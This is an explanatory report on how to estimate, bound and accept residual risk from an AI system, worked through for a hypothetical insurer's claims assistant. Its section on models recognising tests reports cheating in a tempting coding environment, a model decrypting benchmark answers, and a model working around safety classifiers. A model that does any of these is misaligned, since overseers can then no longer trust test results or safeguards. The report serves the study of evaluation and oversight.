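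Most forecasts for three models in the GPT-5 series came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on those prompts. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better only in the categories that changed substantially, which matter most in release decisions.

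The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test system had been a perfect copy of the live one.

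This method suits the insurer unusually well. Each claim arrives as one bundle of papers, so the insurer can run last month's claims through the new version without guessing how a customer would have replied. The insurer would need to reproduce the live system closely, including the programs that scan the papers and fetch the policy, and would still need specialists to decide which refusals were wrong.

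### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so rare that a representative test will usually contain none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored. Even at a rate of 0.01%, about three in four tests of 3,000 completions would contain no such case.

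*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from tests without failures. The method measures a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will misbehave when it receives that query, whereas a single run shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. Researchers can estimate this probability by running the query many times. For a specific output, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each fragment of text. For example, if an assistant would wrongly refuse one claim once in 20 runs and another once in a million, both claims could pass a single test.

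The insurer could apply the method to a sample of 1,000 claims. It would measure each claim's elicitation probability, p, convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the claims from highest to lowest. Each claim also has a rarity, n, meaning that one claim in n is at least as risky. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect that the scores of the highest-risk claims rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores, extend it to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

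Suppose, as an invented example, that the riskiest claim in 100 has a 1% chance of being wrongly refused and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The value of −ln p then falls from 4.61 to 3.00, or to 65% of what it was. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of claims, it reaches 1.95 for the riskiest claim in 10,000 and 1.27 for the riskiest in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 14% and 28%. The insurer could therefore expect a month's claims to include one that the assistant would wrongly refuse more than a quarter of the time, although no claim in the test came close to that.

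The same line helps forecast whether any failure will occur. If claim i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when every pᵢ is tiny. If each of the month's 100,000 claims had a one in 100,000 chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to make a model reveal how to produce the substance. They used small samples of queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in the main misuse experiment, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34%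 of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than the highest ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test alone gives no estimate of the worst case. The method depends on the small sample and the later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it with attackers who adapt to the model or users who bring new kinds of task. Each line is based on only ten scores, so one unusual query can shift the forecast considerably. The researchers tested increases of up to a thousandfold, which covers going from 1,000 claims to 100,000, but they did not study the insurer's subject matter.

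Replaying real conversations can miss rare failures too. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest including more of the riskier conversations and correcting the estimate for this, but a failure that depends on an ability earlier models lacked could still be missed.

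### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a large and representative set of questions can give the wrong failure rate.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model scored highest. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared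 with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Models whose weights anyone can download have been less consistent at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 such models could do so better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.714. The gap between Chinese and American models may be closing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

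A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested may not think about it unprompted. To check, developers often search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied.

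Anthropic uses internal evidence of this kind in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

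Experiments differ on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the result comes from a single environment.

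Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite problem at OpenAI. They studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, while telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate substantially. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore fail in a test where it would have succeeded in real use. Recognising a test can also inflate a score directly. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs of a web-research test in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

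A pass is much weaker evidence if the model might have recognised the test. Suppose the assistant recognised 99% of the insurer's 3,000 test claims as tests and handled those more carefully. Only the other 30 would show how it treats claims it believes are real, and the bound on serious errors would rise from 0.1% to about 10%. This is a worst case, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a claims assistant would behave this way. But Li and colleagues are right that a safety argument based on a recognisable test has to account for the possibility.

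The best available remedy is to make tests hard to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use. The insurer can use real claims in their original form, which gives it an advantage over a developer who writes tests by hand. It should avoid obvious labels in the test claims, such as customers named "Test Customer" or policy numbers that are all zeros.

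### The same limits in ordinary software

Engineers cannot prove by testing that software is reliable enough for life-critical uses, even when it is ordinary software rather than AI. The strongest arguments for this are in two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers who tested one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

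Fixing the faults that testing reveals doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experimental program and calculated that the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 faults were removed, but that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

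Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to go wrong on the same ones. An insurer that used a second model to check the first would have to consider that both might fail on the same inputs.

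A supplier's good record also adds only limited confidence in its next system. If an observer starts with no opinion and a development method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four reliable models in a row, the chance that the fifth is reliable would be five in six. Safety engineers have long accepted such limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

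The arithmetic of testing is the same for a trained model and an ordinary program. The insurer needs much less reliability than an aircraft maker. It can measure a 1% rate of wrong refusals with a few thousand claims, and Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish moderate reliability. The insurer's estimate is more likely to be wrong because the claims were unrepresentative or the model has changed than because it ran too few tests.

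The main remaining difference is that engineers can conclude more from a test of the insurer's intake program than from a test of the assistant, because they can read the program's code. The code compares a number of days with 30 and ignores the customer's name and handwriting, so an engineer who has read it knows that one test on day 30 covers every customer who files that day. A different name or page layout might change the assistant's decision, and nobody can yet rule this out by reading its parameters. Littlewood and Strigini also list simple designs, small changes from a trusted version and mathematical proof as reasons for confidence before testing. They considered all of these weaker for software than for machinery, and in 1993 they knew of no practical problem small enough for proof to give almost complete assurance. These reasons are weaker still for the assistant, because retraining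 can alter any of its parameters and no exact specification defines a valid claim.

Ordinary software also has no evaluation awareness unless somebody programs it to detect a test. The intake program will treat a test claim filed on day 30 exactly as it treats a real one, but the insurer has to check whether the assistant does the same.

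## Deciding what remaining risk to accept

Some risk remains after testing and repair, and the insurer has to decide whether to use the assistant anyway. The usual rule is to multiply the likelihood of a harm by its severity and compare the result with a limit chosen in advance.

Older industries have fixed limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, safety engineers commonly apply the ALARP principle, which requires the operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

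The US aviation regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk for the whole industry, whereas the insurer would set its own. The insurer has a reason to choose a lenient limit because the harm falls mostly on its customers.

### Two answers from one test

Suppose the insurer will tolerate $1 million a month in expected harm from serious errors, meaning wrong refusals that cost a customer $50,000 or more. (All the insurer's figures are illustrative.) If each error costs $50,000, the limit allows 20 a month. The 3,000 tests without a serious error are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 100 a month. The insurer should release the assistant if the true number is 10, which would cause $500,000 of harm a month, but not if it is 100, which would cause $5 million.

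If the insurer averages over the range, the result depends on how it calculates the average. The method that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI gives 17 serious errors a month and about $830,000 of harm, which is within the limit. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a supplier's record gives a 1 in 3,002 chance of a serious error on the next claim. That means 33 serious errors a month and nearly $1.7 million of harm, which is well over the limit. Both are standard ways of representing an observer who had no opinion before the test.

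The insurer can solve part of this problem by running more tests. With 15,000 clean tests, the upper end of the range would fall to 20 a month, and specialists would need about 2,500 hours to work out the correct decisions for the test claims. But tests on old claims can't show how the assistant will treat kinds of invoice that don't exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A manager who sees only "$830,000" would not know that the same test results are also consistent with $5 million.

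### Comparing the assistant with what came before

Many AI developers judge a new system by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the system and the risk in some baseline situation. A similar principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. If the insurer's own staff used to make 40 serious errors a month, an assistant that makes 30 would exceed the $1 million limit and still leave customers better off. The insurer lacks the records to make this comparison.

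Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines when assessing a new model, comparing it with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. When the baseline moves, risk can grow without anyone noticing. For example, seven updates that each increased harm by 10% would almost double it, although each increase would look small. The insurer could prevent this by also comparing every update with the first version it approved.

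A system also has more than one risk. The insurer's assistant might leak medical details or refuse Portuguese speakers more often than other customers. Developers' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues say it is unclear how to combine different harms, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. A weighted sum would let savings elsewhere offset discrimination, so the insurer would do better to set a separate limit for discrimination.

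### Expert estimates and safety margins

When records are scarce, the insurer can get estimates from people who know the work. In a structured exercise, it breaks the harm into steps and asks several experts separately for a low, middle and high estimate for each step. The experts explain their reasoning, compare answers and revise them. Some versions include questions with known answers to check whose ranges are realistic.

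One worry is that the assistant will treat AI-written invoices as a sign of fraud. Suppose the experts' middle estimates are that 3% of claims will soon include such an invoice, that the assistant will wrongly refuse 3% of those claims, and that 3% of these refusals will be serious errors. That makes 2.7 serious errors a month. If each estimate could be three times higher or lower, the range runs from 0.1 to 73, which again includes the limit of 20. All three estimates are unlikely to be too low at once, unless the experts share a mistaken assumption. The exercise is still useful because it shows the insurer what to measure. Staff could write several hundred invoices with AI tools and find out how often the assistant refuses claims that include them.

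Researchers have used similar methods for more severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe one that divides a scenario into steps, estimates each step without AI, uses benchmark results to judge how much AI changes it, and combines the figures statistically. Researchers have applied this method to nine cybersecurity risk models. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Such estimates are hard to check because the events are rare or have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues think researchers have not studied enough how expert estimates should be used for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) or what their limits are.

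A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the estimated risk and the limit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for one when developers of the most capable models decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for three things:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after its assessment
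- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that do not bring out everything the model can do
- safeguards that people disable or get around

If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer should add safeguards and reassess the model, hold it back, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that goes ahead has to give its reasons in a report on the model. The Code allows risk estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". Words suit risks that nobody can quantify, but they make it hard to tell how large a margin separates "moderate" from a limit. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the margin.

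Even when the risk has been estimated numerically, somebody has to choose the size of the safety margin. Most of OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations came within a factor of five of the real rate, so the insurer might divide its limit by five and accept an estimate of at most 4 serious errors a month, which would rule out the estimate of 17. But OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about 21 times too low, so a fivefold margin would not have covered it. A margin large enough to cover every conceivable forecasting mistake would prevent any release.

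### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular measures, instead of estimating probabilities. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus unless the model has stronger safeguards. This approach needs a test that reliably detects the ability and a good reason to think the ability leads to harm.

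The main advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can test for an ability before anyone has been harmed. However, Ziosi and colleagues object that a threshold mainly captures whether a harm is possible and often leaves out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who might want to cause it. This makes it hard to tell whether the safeguards are proportionate. Companies also apply thresholds differently. Under Meta's 2025 framework, reaching a threshold stops a release or further development, while under Anthropic's and OpenAI's, each threshold brings stricter safeguards.

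Capability thresholds would do little to help the insurer, because bias against handwritten invoices is not a capability, and a weak model can have it as easily as a strong one. Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about risks to fundamental rights, which cannot be identified from a model's performance alone.

Even where ability is the right thing to measure, tests may measure it less well as models improve. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an update called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities, which affect how much AI can speed up AI research, "are getting harder to measure". If a test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, a developer can't use it to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

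### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leading AI companies began to debate whether a single number, perplexity, could serve as the basis for limits on AI capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N fragments, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(i))

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The natural logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss when researchers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower values are better.

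In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

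There is a good case for the measure. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) grants that pretraining loss has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pretraining loss also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR researcher makes this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). In the same post, METR's Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

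In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Lorica compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that a limit on loss alone would have treated as equals because their loss was roughly the same. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

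Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into fragments. A model that uses longer fragments makes fewer but harder predictions, so its perplexity can be higher even if it predicts the whole text equally well. This matters less when a company compares its own models on one fixed text, but the results are still open to dispute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of research at once.

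Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their headlines suggest. According to Kaplan, Pachocki wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", which companies would not cross until they had reached a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Perplexity seems more useful as a reason to examine a model more closely than as the only test of whether a company may build it.

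People are tempted to get around a limit through whatever it does not measure. For example, an insurer that judged its assistant by the number of appeals could improve the figure by making appeals harder to file. Lawmakers have already relied on an indirect measure that began to fail. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws then in preparation were largely based on the assumption that AI would become more capable through larger-scale pretraining. Companies were already turning to another method, letting models reason for longer before they answer.

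### A safety case for the claims assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine test results, expert estimates and facts about how people use the system, and its writers must show how these support the decision.

Suppose the insurer has now completed 15,000 tests without a serious error. Its main claim is that over the next three months, version 2 of the assistant will cause no more than $1 million a month in expected harm from serious errors. Four smaller claims support it.

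| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant makes at most 20 serious errors a month | A worse version would probably have made one in testing | No serious errors in 15,000 past claims | New claims differ from old ones, or the assistant recognised the test |
| A serious error costs the customer $50,000 on average | Future losses will resemble past ones | Five years of records on large claims | A few refused factory fires cost millions each |
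| The live system matches the tested one | Test results apply only to the version tested | A daily log of the model version and settings | The provider changes the model but keeps the version number |
| Staff would soon discover a rise in serious errors | Specialists decide a sample of refusals again each week | A trial in which they found errors planted by a colleague | The sample is too small to contain rare errors |

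The last column is the most useful, and the insurer should have someone who gains nothing from the release fill it in. Narrowing the use can remove some doubts. If factory fires could make the estimate of average cost unreliable, the insurer can exclude commercial claims from the assistant's work and debate only the risk of using it for other claims.

Dykstra (2026) writes in *Accountable partial understanding* that security teams have usually recorded whatever they could not find out as accepted risk. Dykstra wants organisations to state their assumptions and remaining unknowns, let others inspect the evidence, name the people responsible, and keep all of this up to date as the system changes. At the insurer, a named manager would be responsible for each doubt in the table, and approval would lapse if, for example, the daily log showed a new model version.

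Safety cases come from industries with mature technology, and Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit frontier AI. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has identified, and it is less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A long and tidy document may then create false confidence. The claims assistant suits a safety case better than a general-purpose model does, because it does one job and the insurer can list most of the ways it could harm a customer. Some frontier developers have also used safety cases only for particular risks.

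### Reducing vulnerability

The insurer can also make the decision depend less on the unknown probability. Suppose a fast appeal with an immediate interim payment would cut the average loss from a serious error from $50,000 to $10,000. Even 100 serious errors a month would then cause $1 million of harm, which is just within the limit, so the insurer would no longer need to know the exact number between 0 and 100.

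Three researchers recommend this approach for society as a whole in a guide for policymakers, written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that the guide shifts attention from predicting probabilities to reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and preserving the ability to adapt. For example, people may know that AI can help with certain cyber tasks but not how many more attacks will follow. A hospital that can restore its records from backups is safer however many attacks follow.

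This approach requires some idea of what could be damaged, as well as money for protections that may never be needed. It fails when the harm is too large or too sudden to absorb, or when the protection does not reach the victims. For example, an appeals process does not help a customer who believes the assistant's reason for refusing the claim and so never appeals. A company may also use other people's resilience as an excuse for not preventing harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends stronger cyber defences and public health plans, but says resilience should not excuse risks that could have been prevented at their source.

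### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Governments face the insurer's problem on a larger scale. If they act early, they rely on limited information, but conclusive data may come too late to prevent harm. Régis and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term also used in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment for policymakers.

Waiting is risky because exposure grows in the meantime. Régis and colleagues cite OECD figures for the share of firms using AI, which rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Early action can be modest. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Landymore reports that no specific security incident prompted the delay. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using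 a new frontier model to improve later ones.

But early rules may address the wrong danger or rest on a technical assumption that soon becomes outdated, as the laws Caputo examined did. They can also delay something beneficial. If the insurer's staff make 40 serious errors a month and the assistant would make 17, each month of delay results in 23 avoidable serious errors. If the assistant would make 100, releasing it adds 60 a month. If these were the only two possibilities, release would reduce expected harm as long as the chance of the worse one was below about 28%. The insurer does not know that chance, so people can argue for either waiting or releasing as the way to protect customers.

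The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the missing evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can speed it up. The insurer can get evidence sooner by running a trial on a tenth of its claims. If the true rate is 100 serious errors in 100,000 claims, the trial will produce about 10 in the first month, compared with one or two if the rate is 17. Specialists who reviewed every refusal in the trial could probably tell which rate was closer, and could pay the customers who had been wrongly refused. A trial is much less useful for a harm that nobody can reverse, such as the release of a dangerous virus, because the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. The argument for acting early is strongest for such harms, even though their probability is hardest to estimate.

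## How human trust turns AI errors into harm

The assistant's wrong decision causes harm only if a reviewer accepts it and the insurer then acts on it, by sending the refusal letter or paying the fraudulent claim. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study that covers this whole sequence. Software wrongly read some electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received drugs they did not need.

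Many organisations depend on people to catch AI errors before they cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors people catch, which can change when the AI system changes.

### Counting escaped errors

The number of errors that get past review is

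escaped errors = errors × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the assistant makes an error of some kind in 4% of its 100,000 monthly decisions, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors. (These rates are invented, and higher than the earlier ones to make the effect easy to see.) The reviewers miss 800 of the 4,000 errors. The provider then supplies a better model that errs in 2% of decisions, but the reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the errors. They now miss 1,200 of 2,000, so the number of errors that take effect rises by 50% even though the assistant makes half as many.

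| Error rate | Errors a month | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,000 | 80% | 800 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 80% | 400 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 60% | 800 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 40% | 1,200 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 0% | 500 |

More errors get past review with the better model if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate halves, so the share missed has to more than double, from 20% to over 40%. If reviewers already missed half the errors, the number getting through could not rise, because they cannot miss more than 100%. It also could not rise if the new model erred in less than 0.8% of decisions, because fewer than 800 errors a month would get through even without review. The risk is greatest when reviewers now catch most errors and the new model still makes enough errors to need review.

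The catch rate can fall even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose half of the original 4,000 errors were obvious and reviewers caught all of those, along with 60% of the subtle ones. If the new model makes only the subtle errors, the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%, but 800 errors still escape. More errors will escape only if reviewers miss errors they would previously have caught or the new model makes errors that are harder to spot.

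*EduPanel* (2026) shows that larger AI errors can be easier to detect. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately changed. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. They also often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised their own rating in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17% of cases where it was right. If a reviewer at the insurer doubts a wrong refusal but lets it stand, the error remains uncorrected.

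The formula also needs the right number of decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. This can happen without any change in how carefully people work.

### What calibrated trust would look like

A reviewer with calibrated trust will sensibly spend less time checking a better model's output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much less, using a mathematical model from the theory of searching for hidden objects. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes on average to find an existing error. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/4). Suppose also that an error takes 500 minutes longer to fix if the reviewer misses it.

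If a claim contains an undetected error, the reviewer has about a one in four chance of finding it in the next minute, which would save 500 minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile until the probability that the claim contains an undetected error falls to 4/500, or 0.8%. This stopping point does not depend on how often the assistant errs. The reviewer reaches it after 6.4 minutes if the error rate is 4%, having caught 80% of the errors, and after 3.7 minutes if the error rate is 2%, having caught 60%. In both cases, 800 errors a month escape. In this model, a more accurate AI system shortens the checking but does not reduce the number of errors that escape, until the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

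The harmful result in the table occurs only if the reviewer also misjudges the error rate. A reviewer who believes it is 1.33% when it is really 2% will stop after two minutes and catch only 40% of the errors. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of 1.5 multiplies the escaped errors by 1.5. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. Joint performance improves with the AI system's ability when people judge that ability correctly, and improves more slowly when they underrate it. When they overrate it, a more capable system can make joint performance worse over some range.

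Lijo also assumes that reviewers care about all the harm from an escaped error, whoever bears it. At the insurer, the customer bears most of it. A reviewer who counted only 100 of the 500 minutes would stop checking once the probability of an error fell to 4/100, so they would not check even the original assistant's output. Escaped errors can therefore come from weak incentives as well as misplaced trust.

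Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewers checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told them that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer figures. At least one wrong figure got through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when they knew the true rate. This supports the logic of the model but is weak evidence of how human reviewers behave.

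### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. About 1% of the service's cases showed cancer in that period, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

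The laboratory session differed from the clinic in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that finding a cancer would not change anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less motivated there, so motivation is unlikely to explain the result.

Extremely rare targets may be even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The insurer's tolerable limit of 20 serious errors in 100,000 claims is a rate of 0.02%, which is below that 0.15% threshold.

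Other experiments make the effect look less inevitable. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) suggests that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if people can correct a hasty answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

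All these people were looking for something in an image, whereas the insurer's reviewer compares an invoice with a policy. The drop in the assistant's error rate from 4% to 2% is also much smaller than the drop from 50% to 1% in Wolfe's experiment. The evidence is a good reason to measure the catch rate again after the assistant improves, but the insurer cannot use it to predict the new rate.

### Lapses of attention

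After approving a hundred correct refusals in a row, a reviewer may look less closely at the next one. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate their attention.

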